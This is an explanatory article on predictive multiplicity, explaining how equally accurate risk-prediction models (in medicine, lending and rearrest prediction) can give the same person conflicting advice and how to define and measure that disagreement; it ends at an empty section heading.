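# When equally good AI models give the same person conflicting advice

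## Why equally accurate models disagree about the same person

A risk prediction is a model's estimate of the probability that something will happen to a person, such as an illness, a loan default or a new arrest. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to treat, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. For many such tasks, developers can build several models that perform about equally well overall but give conflicting predictions for some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. An organisation normally deploys just one model, so when the models conflict about a person, the prediction that person gets depends on which model the organisation picked.

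### How a risk prediction comes about

Developers start with past cases for which they have some facts, called features or predictors (age, say, or blood pressure), and a record of what happened. A training procedure adjusts a formula until its output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the developers then apply the formula to people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The formula may be a short weighted sum or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. British GPs use a formula called QRISK3 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes another, CRASH, for hospital patients with a traumatic brain injury. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, CRASH gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months.

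A predicted risk describes a group. Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might explain a 30% risk of death within five years by saying that, among 100 people with the same characteristics, about 30 would die in that time and 70 would not. Nobody can tell from the figure whether this patient will be among the 30. The characteristics are the ones the model uses, so two models that use different characteristics compare the patient with different groups.

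Turning a risk estimate into advice requires someone to set a threshold, and near that threshold a tiny difference in the estimate can reverse the advice. Riley and colleagues describe a patient who would choose a prostate biopsy if the risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted formula gave a risk of 5.1%, which favors a biopsy, but refitting it many times on resampled data and averaging the results gave 4.7%, which is below the patient's threshold. Both calculations are defensible, though Riley and colleagues prefer the second.

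### What accuracy measures, and what it leaves open

Developers need to test a model on cases that weren't used to train it. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) explains that performance often looks excellent on the data used to develop a model and much worse on separate data, even from the same population. The simplest score is accuracy, which *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) defines as the fraction of predictions that are correct. Developers can't measure accuracy on every possible applicant, so they estimate it from the data they have. For models that output probabilities, calibration also matters. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% risk should have the outcome. Accuracy and calibration are both averages over many people, so they don't determine what a model predicts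 for any one person.

Suppose two models, A and B, each classify 90 of 100 people correctly. If A's ten errors fall on the same people as B's, the models agree about everybody. If they share five errors, A alone is wrong about five people and B alone is wrong about another five, so they disagree about ten. If the errors fall on entirely different people, the models disagree about 20. Both models are 90% accurate in all three cases. A bigger test set would not help if the true error rates are equal, because it would only measure the same 90% more precisely.

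For yes-or-no predictions the arithmetic is:

disagreements = A's errors + B's errors − 2 × (errors they share)

Two models that are both right about a person must give the same answer, so every disagreement involves at least one error, and the share of people they disagree about can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of this bound for a baseline model and its competitors. If the baseline has error rate R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, the two conflict on at most 2R + ε of the cases. Black and colleagues show that disagreement can essentially reach the general bound, using a set of models that are each wrong about exactly one person, with no two wrong about the same person.

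When prediction is hard, the bound allows a lot of disagreement. Marx and colleagues used the COMPAS dataset, published by the news organisation ProPublica, to predict whether people would face a new arrest. Their best linear model (a weighted sum of features with a cut-off) got 32.7% of the training cases wrong. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the bound would allow conflicting predictions for about 66% of people. In the worst case they found, switching to a model one percentage point less accurate could change the prediction for 17% of people. Their figures imply that both models made the same wrong prediction for roughly a quarter of people.

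The bound applies to pairs of models. With more models, the number of people who could have received a different answer can be well above it. Marx and colleagues construct a toy problem with 100 data points and four linear models, each of which errs on a different quarter of the points. Any two of the models disagree on 50 points, but all 100 points receive conflicting predictions when the four are considered together. The proportion of people in a dataset about whom at least one equally good model disagrees with the others is called ambiguity. In the COMPAS data, ambiguity is 44% for models within the one-point tolerance.

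Making models more accurate can either reduce disagreement or increase it. Black and colleagues prove that disagreement shrinks to zero as error approaches the lowest level any model could reach, provided every outcome is more predictable than a coin flip. But real models are far from that limit, and developers often gain accuracy by moving to more flexible models, whose predictions change more when training changes slightly. Black and colleagues show that this can increase disagreement.

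The evidence from medical imaging is more encouraging. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) compares a smaller and a larger version of the same network. On breast ultrasound, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images on which all the models agreed rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, it was no more accurate and total disagreement barely changed, although some stable images became unstable and some unstable ones became stable. Accuracy is worth pursuing, but a deployer can't assume that more accurate models will disagree about fewer people.

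### Where the different models come from

Each decision developers make in building a model can change its predictions. A different sample of past cases gives a different formula. In simulations that Riley and colleagues present, models built from small samples could put the same person's risk almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Developers also choose the features, and one team may leave out something another includes. They choose settings, such as how heavily training penalises complicated formulas. They also choose a random seed, usually without thinking about it. The seed is the number that fixes the computer's chance draws during training, such as a neural network's starting weights or the order in which it processes the cases.

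Changing only a network's random starting weights can change a person's diagnosis. Lockfisch and colleagues trained a group of 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design. The networks in each group differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks were statistically distinguishable from the best in their group, yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell group to 50% in one breast-ultrasound group. The 50% may not come entirely from equally good networks. In another breast-ultrasound group, accuracy differed by as much as 16% between networks and the test still could not tell them apart, partly because there were too few cases.

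In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used larger test sets and varied one source of chance at a time across pools of 100 networks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 10,000 test pictures of objects and animals, average accuracy was about 86%, with a standard deviation of half a point or less. Up to about half of the pictures still got conflicting labels, though a picture counts as conflicting if even one network in the pool labels it differently. Starting weights generally caused the most disagreement on datasets made of rows of numbers, but the sources of chance differed much less in their effects on pictures. For several of the datasets, most cases were stable and the conflict was concentrated in a minority of them.

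### From the Rashomon effect to predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew about competing models long before anyone worried about the people those models affect. Breiman (2001) quotes a 1989 textbook by McCullagh and Nelder: "Data will often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models". Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident.

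Breiman's main example was a linear regression that may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error, though each implies that a different set of variables matters. He also found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from random starting weights produced 32 distinct solutions of about equal quality.

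Breiman argued that when several models fit equally well, nobody should rely on just one of them to explain how nature works. Marx and colleagues looked at the effect on individuals. They defined predictive multiplicity as what happens when models that perform almost equally well on a prediction problem give some people conflicting predictions, and proposed that developers report it just as they report test error. A set of equally good models, called a "Rashomon set" in this literature, contains every model whose overall performance is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Black and colleagues then asked how a lender can justify a rejection to an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved.

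*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), the first systematic review of the subject, found 80 papers centred on it, 35% of them on conflicting predictions. Only 47.5% explicitly addressed concerns about responsible use, which the reviewers considered low for a field so directly relevant to deployment. They also listed language models among the open problems, since training many models that large for comparison is often infeasible.

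### Error, uncertainty and disagreement

A model is wrong about a person when its prediction does not match what happens. Whether it is wrong does not depend on what other models predict.

A predicted risk is uncertain in two ways. Even if a risk of 30% is exactly right, we still don't know whether this patient will be among the 30 in 100 who have the outcome or the 70 who don't. The 30% is also an estimate from a limited sample. CRASH reports this second kind of uncertainty by giving a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3% for its 59% estimate.

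Disagreement between models is distinct from uncertainty about the outcome and from error. If every good model gives a patient a 50% risk, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but the models don't disagree. Equally good models can also agree and all be wrong, as in the quarter of the COMPAS cases above. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that every network in a group misclassified. When models do disagree, it isn't always possible to tell later which one was mistaken. Suppose treatment starts at a 10% risk, and one model puts a patient's risk at 8% while another puts it at 14%. The advice conflicts, but both figures allow for either outcome, so what happens to that one patient won't show which model was better.

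Uncertainty about the estimate overlaps with disagreement between models, but Ganesh and colleagues distinguish the two by which models are counted. Measures of uncertainty include every model consistent with the data, weighted by plausibility, while multiplicity includes only those good enough to deploy. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models in sharp conflict about a person are arguably incapable of a reliable prediction for that person, however accurate they are overall. Sharp conflict does seem to be a warning sign, but agreement doesn't show that a prediction is reliable, because the models may share a mistake.

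### What makes disagreement arbitrary

Disagreement between models about a person is arbitrary when it comes from modelling choices that nobody can justify with a reason that bears on that person's case. If one model uses a patient's kidney test and another does not, a doctor may have a reason specific to that patient to prefer the first. But nobody can give such a reason for preferring a model trained with random seed 17 to one trained with seed 18.

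Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, though they say most real choices mix the three. A developer who follows convention, picking a type of network because everyone else uses it, has a reason of sorts, but that reason has nothing to do with the applicant whose loan depends on the choice. Black and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary choices from random ones. Someone who allocates public housing by lottery has deliberately left the decision to chance and can defend doing so, whereas a developer makes an arbitrary choice without thought, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice. Whether arbitrariness wrongs the person affected is a separate moral question.

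Someone who deploys or audits such a model has to answer several questions, roughly in this order. Which models count as equally good, and how much do they disagree about this particular person? If the advice comes from a language model, does it change when someone reruns or rewords the question? Could more evidence settle the conflict? If not, the deployer must judge whether the person is being treated unfairly and choose what to recommend anyway. The deployer must also decide whether to tell the person about the conflict and how to word it, and find out what the law requires.

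## Deciding which models count as equally good

Before anyone can say that equally good models disagree about a patient, someone has to decide which models are equally good. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Karolin Frohnapfel and colleagues define the set of equally good models for yes-or-no predictions as follows:

R(H, g₀, ε) = { g in H : acc(g) ≥ acc(g₀) − ε }

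H stands for the models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The most accurate of them is g₀, acc is accuracy on the test data, and ε (epsilon) is the tolerance. If the best tree classifies 80% of people correctly and ε is 0.02, every tree that classifies at least 78% correctly is in the set.

Developers still have to choose the performance measure, the tolerance and the kinds of model. The test data are also only a sample, so a difference in performance between two models may be due to chance.

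### What the models have to be good at

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose two skin-cancer models are both right 90% of the time, but one misses more cancers and the other raises more false alarms. They are not equally good for a clinic that mainly fears missing a cancer. The clinic has a reason to prefer the model that misses fewer, so choosing between them when they disagree isn't arbitrary.

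Developers of medical risk models often use the C statistic to measure how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The C statistic ignores the size of the predicted risks. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example. A model could predict a risk of 50.2% or 50.3% for everybody who falls ill and 50% for everybody else. Its C statistic would be 1, but its predictions would be useless to a doctor. Halving every prediction also wouldn't change the C statistic, but a patient whose predicted risk fell from 12% to 6% might lose a treatment that starts at 10%.

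A calibration check would detect the halving. Some researchers use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for ill, 0 for not ill). It reflects both ranking and calibration, but it is hard to interpret when the outcome is rare. If 3 people in 100 fall ill, a model that gives everyone a 3% risk scores about 0.029, where 0 is perfect. A much more useful model's score may differ only in the third decimal place.

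Developers can use several measures to decide which models are equally good. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives each measure its own tolerance and requires a model to meet all of them, so adding a requirement can only remove models from the set.

### How much worse a model may be

In research on simple models such as small trees, the tolerance typically corresponds to a 1–3% drop in accuracy, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025). Some researchers instead make the tolerance proportional to the lowest error. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026), for example, admits any model whose expected error is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. The two conventions can differ a lot. One extra percentage point of error means about 3% more errors for the best linear model on the COMPAS data, which gets 32.7%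 of cases wrong, but 50% more for a model that gets 2% wrong.

Raising the tolerance admits more disagreement. Suppose five models advise on whether to treat three patients:

| Model | Accuracy | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | treat | treat | treat |
| B | 79.6% | treat | don't treat | treat |
| C | 79.2% | treat | treat | treat |
| D | 78.3% | treat | treat | don't treat |
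| E | 76.0% | don't treat | treat | treat |

With a tolerance of half a point, the set contains A and B, and only Ben gets conflicting advice. At two points, the set also includes D, and Carla gets conflicting advice too. At four points, all three patients get conflicting advice. Raising the tolerance can add models but never removes them, so ambiguity (the share of people with any conflicting prediction) can't fall. But the models can agree more about one person as the set grows. They split one to one about Ben at half a point and four to one at four points.

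ε is commonly chosen on practical grounds, by how much performance the deployer is willing to give up, or on statistical grounds, by how far apart two models must be before the data can distinguish them. Marx and colleagues favour a version of the statistical approach. They want the set to be wide enough that it probably includes whichever model would do best once deployed, since a model slightly behind in training may be ahead in deployment. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that developers might keep ε much smaller than the gap between training and test error, but notes that a larger ε gives them more models to choose from. The right width seems to depend on the purpose. A developer searching for a simpler or fairer model can use a large ε, because they will inspect whatever they find, but an auditor who wants to tell a rejected applicant that an equally good model would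 have approved them needs a small one.

Researchers can also avoid fixing ε in advance. Marx and colleagues calculate the disagreement for every tolerance and plot the curve, so readers can see whether a small change in ε changes the result a lot. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53% at a tolerance of one percentage point, so the tolerance alone isn't enough to infer the amount of disagreement.

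### Which kinds of model to admit

The same error tolerance can admit several kinds of model on one dataset and only one kind on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) admits every model whose mean squared error is within 15% of the lowest. On a dataset of California house prices, 16 models qualified, and all of them used boosting, which adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On a dataset of wine ratings, 27 models qualified, of which 11 used boosting and 16 averaged many separately grown trees. The 15% was chosen as a stable midpoint after checking how the size of the set changed with the tolerance. That makes the set convenient to study but doesn't show that a 15% larger error is harmless.

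If a developer considers only one kind of model, g₀ may be a poor reference. Suppose the best linear model is 75% accurate and a boosting model reaches 80%. With a two-point tolerance, including boosting models would rule out every linear model, so any disagreements among the linear models would be between inferior models. A developer may still have a good reason to use only linear models, such as wanting a formula that a doctor can check by hand, but should then say that the result applies only to linear models.

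### Whether the difference is more than chance

Lockfisch and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval around the error rate of the best network in each group and counted another network as equally good if its own interval overlapped that one. This test is much stricter when there are more test cases. A network had to be within one percentage point of the best on 3,421 blood-cell images, but could be 11 to 13 points behind on 156 breast ultrasounds. For one design, the best network got 7.1% of the ultrasounds wrong, and a network that got 17% wrong would still have counted as equally good.

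With few test cases, "statistically indistinguishable" mostly means that there is too little data to tell which model is better. It would be odd for a hospital to tell a patient that two models are equally good on that basis.

A paired test can detect smaller differences between models with the same data. McNemar's test uses only the cases where exactly one model is right. If the models are equally good, those cases should split about evenly between them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, model A is 90% accurate and model B is 88% accurate, with A alone right on 40 cases and B alone right on 20. Their separate confidence intervals overlap, but a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time if the models were equally good.

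Lockfisch and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and the results can differ greatly. For one network design on abdominal CT scans, 48 of the 50 networks passed the interval test, but only 6 of the other 49 were indistinguishable from the best under McNemar's test on the test images. The McNemar result probably overstates the real differences, because the best of 50 networks is ahead partly by luck. When they compared the others with the first network they had trained, 33 of 49 were indistinguishable from it. Networks that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test images, and vice versa.

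It is probably safest for the deployer to first decide how large a loss of performance would matter, and then check whether the test set is big enough to detect a loss of that size. If it isn't, the deployer needs more test cases before calling the models equally good.

### The heart-risk study

The best-known medical study of disagreement between risk models also shows how a poorly chosen performance measure can admit models that shouldn't count as equally good. Li and colleagues used the records of 3.6 million patients aged 25 to 84 at 391 English general practices. None had a history of cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription. The researchers predicted each patient's ten-year cardiovascular risk with 19 techniques, including QRISK3, other traditional statistical models, random forests (which average many decision trees) and neural networks. They selected 1,200 machine-learning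 models by C statistic. Nearly all the models used the same predictors as QRISK3.

The models looked interchangeable overall, with C statistics of about 0.87 and Brier scores of about 0.03, but their predictions for individual patients differed widely. For patients whose risk QRISK3 put at 9.5–10.5%, a random forest predicted 2.9% to 9.2% and a neural network predicted 2.4% to 7.2%. According to the University of Manchester's *‘Revolutionary’ algorithms underestimate risk to patients*, GPs at the time used QRISK to find patients with a risk of 10% or more, who should get statins. The random forest and neural network ranges are both entirely below that threshold.

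Li and colleagues also counted how many patients crossed a threshold of 7.5%. Of the 223,815 patients above it on QRISK3, 57.8% (about 129,000) fell below it on another model. Of the 691,664 at or below it, 13.6% (about 94,000) rose above it.

Many of the models had a defect, so their disagreement doesn't by itself show that a patient's statin prescription depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Some patients move away or die before the ten years are up, and statisticians call their records censored. A survival model, such as QRISK3, accounts for how long each person was observed, but many popular machine-learning programs treat anyone without a recorded heart attack or stroke as having stayed healthy for ten years.

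Suppose 1,000 patients have a true ten-year risk of 10%, spread evenly over the years, and half of them leave the practice after two years. The practice records 50 cases among the 500 who stay, but among the 500 who leave, it records only the 10 that occur before they go. A model fitted to these records without accounting for the departures would estimate the risk at 6%, or 60 cases in 1,000 patients.

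The results fit this explanation. For 95% of patients, the neural network's predicted risk lay between 23.2 points below QRISK3's and 0.1 points above it. Differences that nearly all run in one direction suggest that one model is biased. A calibration check that accounted for length of follow-up confirmed that the models that ignored censoring underestimated risk. The C statistic could not have detected this, because it only measures how well a model ranks patients. The Brier scores were similar, so they didn't reveal it either.

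So part of the disagreement came from a fault in some of the models, and a developer who required good calibration would have excluded those models. The fault doesn't seem to explain all of the disagreement, because some models moved patients up across the threshold, which a model that only underestimated everyone's risk would never do. Some of those models may have had faults of their own, though. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis without the patients lost to follow-up, the predictions shifted but varied just as much. The same type of algorithm also gave different predictions in different software packages. The published figures don't show how much of the disagreement would remain among models that all handled censoring properly.

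### How to find the models in the set

For very simple models, a computer can list the entire set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds the best small tree, then the second best, and so on, until the next tree falls outside the tolerance or the algorithm reaches a chosen number of trees. An earlier algorithm, TreeFARMS, also computes the full set for small trees that use only yes-or-no questions. Neural networks have far too many good solutions for anyone to list them all.

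Linear models allow a more direct search for conflicting predictions. For a given person, Marx and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the most accurate linear model that reverses the baseline prediction. If that model's error is within ε of the baseline's, the person has conflicting predictions. In the COMPAS data, they found a person who would be arrested again according to the baseline but not according to another model. Both models got 32.7% of the training cases and 33.4% of the test cases wrong. The method gives exact answers when the program finishes its search, and upper and lower limits when it runs out of time. It requires a separate optimisation for every person in the dataset.

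For everything else, developers retrain the model many times with different seeds, settings or samples of past cases, and keep the versions that pass the threshold. This works for any kind of model, but it finds only the versions that the training procedure happens to reach. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models on the COMPAS data, varying only the penalty on large weights. Retraining found conflicting predictions for 10% of people, while the exact search found them for 44% at a tolerance of one point.

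Frohnapfel and colleagues got much closer. They compared retraining with TreeFARMS on three datasets, using a tolerance of 0.05 on a score that combined accuracy with a penalty for large trees. On a version of the COMPAS data, TreeFARMS found more than two million trees, which gave conflicting predictions to 52% of people. A set of 500 retrained trees gave conflicting predictions to 48%. This experiment and the earlier one used different models and tolerances, so they aren't strictly comparable. The most likely reason for the better result is that Frohnapfel and colleagues also varied the data.

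### Why the training data have to vary

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known right answer. Half the points lay in two outer clusters, where the label was always the same. The other half lay in a middle cluster where the labels were coin flips, so good models should be evenly divided there. The researchers trained decision trees with different depths, seeds and splitting rules, and changed how much the training data varied.

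When 10,000 trees were trained on one fixed sample of 8,000 points, they behaved similarly even in the middle cluster, and the set missed much of the conflict. Training each tree on an entirely new sample recovered the missing conflict. Developers can rarely collect thousands of new datasets, so the researchers also tried bootstrapping, or drawing cases at random from the existing sample with repeats allowed. Just 200 trees, each trained on 800 cases drawn this way, recovered most of the conflict. They were noticeably worse only at identifying the most evenly split cases.

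This is probably because a deep tree memorises the coin flips in its training sample. Trees trained on the same sample therefore agree with one another, even though the flips contain no pattern to learn.

The second experiment used data from the American Community Survey to predict whether people in California had a job. Each approach produced 253 trees. Using a fixed sample of 7,000 people again revealed the least conflict, and randomly leaving out one of the 13 features also revealed little. Bootstrapping, adding small random errors to the features, and drawing new samples revealed more, and largely identified the same people as having conflicting predictions. Bootstrapping found more people with highly conflicting predictions than drawing new samples did. This isn't necessarily a strength, because the bootstrapped trees were trained on 2,800 or 4,200 draws while the others were trained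 on 7,000 people each, and trees trained on less data vary more.

Both experiments used a tolerance of 0.1, which is hard to accept as a definition of "equally good". In the employment data, the best tree was 77.6% accurate, so a tree at 67.6% qualified. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about 53% of the time. A tree could therefore qualify with only three-fifths of the best tree's improvement over guessing. Sampling error doesn't justify so wide a tolerance either, because with 7,000 test cases the margin of error on each accuracy figure is only about one percentage point.

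The reference model has a further problem in the artificial data, where half the cases are coin flips and no model can expect to be right about more than 75% of them overall. The best tree scored 78.2%, but luck alone could explain the excess, because the luckiest of 10,000 trees should score about three points too high on 2,000 test points. Even when the tolerance is measured from that inflated score, a tree could get about one in seven of the easy cases wrong and still count as equally good.

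The main finding holds up despite this criticism. Frohnapfel and colleagues repeated the employment test with a tolerance of 0.02, using boosted trees and small neural networks, and varying the data again revealed more conflict. They saw the same in nearly all their tests on other datasets, but they set the tolerance in those tests so that at least 200 of 2,000 models would pass, so what counted as good depended on how many models they wanted. The experiments are good evidence that developers should resample their data, but the amounts of conflict found at a tolerance of 0.1 are much weaker evidence about how often equally good models disagree.

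### Which random choices produce disagreement

Neural networks can disagree even when trained on the same data. Apicella and colleagues varied three sources of chance one at a time: the starting weights, the order of the cases, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. To decide which models counted as equally good, they applied ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

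On the tabular datasets, varying the starting weights caused the most disagreement, even though it usually produced the smallest sets of equally good models. Networks with different starting weights varied more in accuracy, so fewer came close to the best, but those that did were more likely to conflict on individual cases. Changing the order of the cases or the dropout gave larger sets whose members mostly agreed. The number of models that qualify is therefore a bad guide to how much they disagree. Varying all three together gave much the same results as varying the starting weights alone, so a developer who can vary only one should choose the starting weights.

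That advice is less certain for pictures. Apicella and colleagues used one network design for the rows of numbers and another for the pictures, so they can't tell whether the three sources had more similar effects on pictures because of the data or the design. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, disagreement levelled off at moderate tolerances, which suggests that a fairly small group of good networks already contained most of the conflict.

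### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If the tolerance is too loose, most of the conflict will come from models near the bottom of the permitted range. An auditor can check this by tightening ε to, say, one point and counting how many people still have conflicting predictions. The test set is too small if the confidence interval is wider than the loss of performance the deployer would accept. An auditor can detect a faulty group of models by checking whether their predictions tend to differ from the others' in the same direction, as with the heart-risk models that ignored censoring, or by checking the calibration of each kind of model separately. The auditor shouldn't remove models just for being in the minority, since that would remove the disagreement the set is supposed to reveal.

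A set can also be too narrow because the developer varied the models too little. In that case, adding a few models trained on resampled data sharply increases the number of people with conflicting predictions. The developer can keep adding models until that number stops rising, which happened early on with the employment data. Training more models also makes the estimated share that qualify more stable. When Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools of networks, this estimate typically varied by about 10 percentage points with 10 networks and by about 3 with 100. Even after a thorough search, finding no conflict about a person means only that none of the models in the set disagreed.

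The set will also be too narrow if luck raised the best model's score, because the threshold is then too high and excludes models that are just as good. Two signs of this are that the best model's score drops when the developer tests it on new cases, and that different models come within the tolerance each time the test data change. The developer can remove most of this problem by choosing the reference model on one set of cases and measuring every model's performance on another.

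## Measuring disagreement about one person

A developer with a set of equally good models can enter one patient's details into all of them and compare the answers. This doesn't require knowing the patient's eventual outcome, so a hospital can do it for a new patient. There are several ways to summarise the comparison, and they can give very different impressions of the same patient.

Ten equally good models estimate the ten-year heart risk of Ana, a hypothetical patient, at 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14%. The average is 9.6%. Her clinic offers treatment from 10%, so she would be offered it based on four of the models but not the other six.

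### Counting the models on each side

The conflict ratio is the share of models on the minority side. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* defines it as follows:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here x is the person, n₁ is the number of models that answer yes and n₀ is the number that answer no. The ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. For Ana it is 4/10, or 0.4.

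An auditor can use the ratio to see how evenly the models split, but not to see which side the clinic's own model is on. Four of the ten models disagree with the clinic's model if it gives Ana 9%, and six disagree if it gives her 11%. The ratio is also imprecise when there are few models. If Ana's ten are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error of her ratio of 0.4 is about 0.15, whereas with 100 models it would be about 0.05.

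Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a measure called self-consistency, which is the probability that two models from the same training process agree about a person. They train B models on resampled data and calculate:

SC(x) = 1 − 2n₀n₁ / (B(B − 1))

For Ana, this gives 1 − 48/90, or 0.47. The formula compares each model only with the other nine. If we draw two models with replacement, so that the same model can come up twice, they agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. With 100 models, the two versions give nearly the same result. Both of Ana's values are near the lowest possible self-consistency, which is about 0.5 rather than 0, so her models are close to maximum disagreement.

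For a given number of models, self-consistency is the conflict ratio on another scale. The more important difference is that Cooper and colleagues include every model the training process produces, whereas the conflict ratio includes only models that have passed a performance test. Low self-consistency could therefore come partly from models that nobody would deploy.

When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS rearrest data, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7. That corresponds to a conflict ratio above roughly 0.18. Nearly a quarter were close to an even split. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, most cases were above 0.9. (The same counting works for repeated runs of a language model, with runs in place of models.)

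### From one person to everybody

Ana's clinic will also want to know how common her situation is. Suppose it has four other patients and runs the same ten models on them:

| Patient | Models that recommend treatment | Conflict ratio | Chance that two models agree (with replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Boris | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Dev | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
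| Ewa | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Ambiguity is the share of people who get conflicting predictions from the models, which here is 3/5, or 0.6. A person is included if even one model in a set of two million gives a different prediction from the rest, so Chloe counts as much as Ana.

A threshold δ (delta) makes the measure less sensitive to lone dissenters:

A_δ = share of people with c(x) > δ

With δ = 0.3, only Ana counts, and ambiguity falls to 0.2. With δ = 0, the formula gives ordinary ambiguity. There is no natural value for δ, and people near the cut-off can be excluded by a tiny margin. Frohnapfel and colleagues use 0.4 to pick out highly conflicting cases, which would exclude Ana, who is at exactly 0.4. It is better to report the share at several values of δ than to choose one. Frohnapfel and colleagues intend δ-ambiguity only for judging a system as a whole, and the conflict ratio for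 decisions about individuals.

Discrepancy is about replacing the deployed model, g₀. It is the largest share of people whose answer would change if the organisation switched to one other model g in the set:

D = max over g of the share of people with g(x) ≠ g₀(x)

Suppose the clinic's model gives Ana 9% and matches the majority of models on everyone else. One of the two models that differ from it on Ewa also puts Ana above 10%, and no other model differs from it on more than one patient. Discrepancy is then 2/5, or 0.4. It can't exceed ambiguity, which counts everyone whose classification would change under at least one other good model, even if it's a different model for each person. For linear models on the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Discrepancy matters to a manager who is thinking of updating the software, and ambiguity to a defendant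 who wonders whether some other good model would have treated them differently.

### The range of risks

All of these measures first reduce a risk to a yes or a no, which can hide large differences in the predicted risk. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, give an artificial example with 400 cases. Two models make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case, and their C statistics are 0.88 and 0.89. Yet for one case, the first model predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second predicts 40.0%. Every measure described so far would show no disagreement. The example proves that such gaps are possible, but it isn't a good guide to how often they occur among models worth using, because both models had calibration errors of 16–17%. A clinic that cared about calibration would probably reject them both.

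Watson-Daniels and colleagues propose reporting the lowest and highest risk that any model in the set gives a person:

V(x) = [min g(x), max g(x)] over all g in the set

Ana's predicted risk ranges from 6% to 14%, depending on which model is used. This range doesn't show where most of the predictions lie. For example, nine models at 6% and one at 14% would produce the same range. It is also not a 95% confidence interval, and adding models to the set can widen the range but never narrow it.

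To find the ends of the range, the researchers set a target risk for each person, such as 10% or 90%, and fit the best model that pushes the person's risk at least that far, rather than just retraining a model and hoping the results vary. If the model still performs within the tolerance, the person could have received that risk. Because this method searches for the worst case, a wide range doesn't mean that an ordinary developer was likely to end up at either extreme.

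They also adapt ambiguity and discrepancy to risks by counting the people whose risk under another model differs from their risk under the baseline model by at least a chosen amount. They call this amount δ as well, but here δ is a gap in risk, so an auditor comparing published ambiguity figures has to check which δ each one uses. If the baseline model gives Ana a risk of 9%, her largest gap is five points, so she would count at a threshold of five points but not at 20.

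Using a threshold of 20 points and a tolerance of 1% on training loss, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found an ambiguity of 35.3% on a breast cancer dataset, 51.4% on COMPAS rearrest data and 95.8% on a sleep apnoea dataset. Discrepancy was only 3.6%, 5.4% and 1.2%. In the apnoea data, for almost every patient there was a nearly optimal model that moved the predicted risk by 20 points or more, but no single model did this to more than about one patient in 80. Someone who saw only one of the two measures would think either that the predictions were worthless or that the choice of model hardly mattered.

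The choice of measure also affects which groups seem most affected by disagreement. On the rearrest data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. Cooper and colleagues found almost identical self-consistency across racial groups in COMPAS. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first comes from a worst-case search over linear models and the second from resampled random forests. Cooper and colleagues also compared white people with everyone else, which could hide a high rate of disagreement in a small group. In artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found more ambiguity for a minority whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's, so an auditor should probably check small groups separately.

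### Bootstrap instability plots

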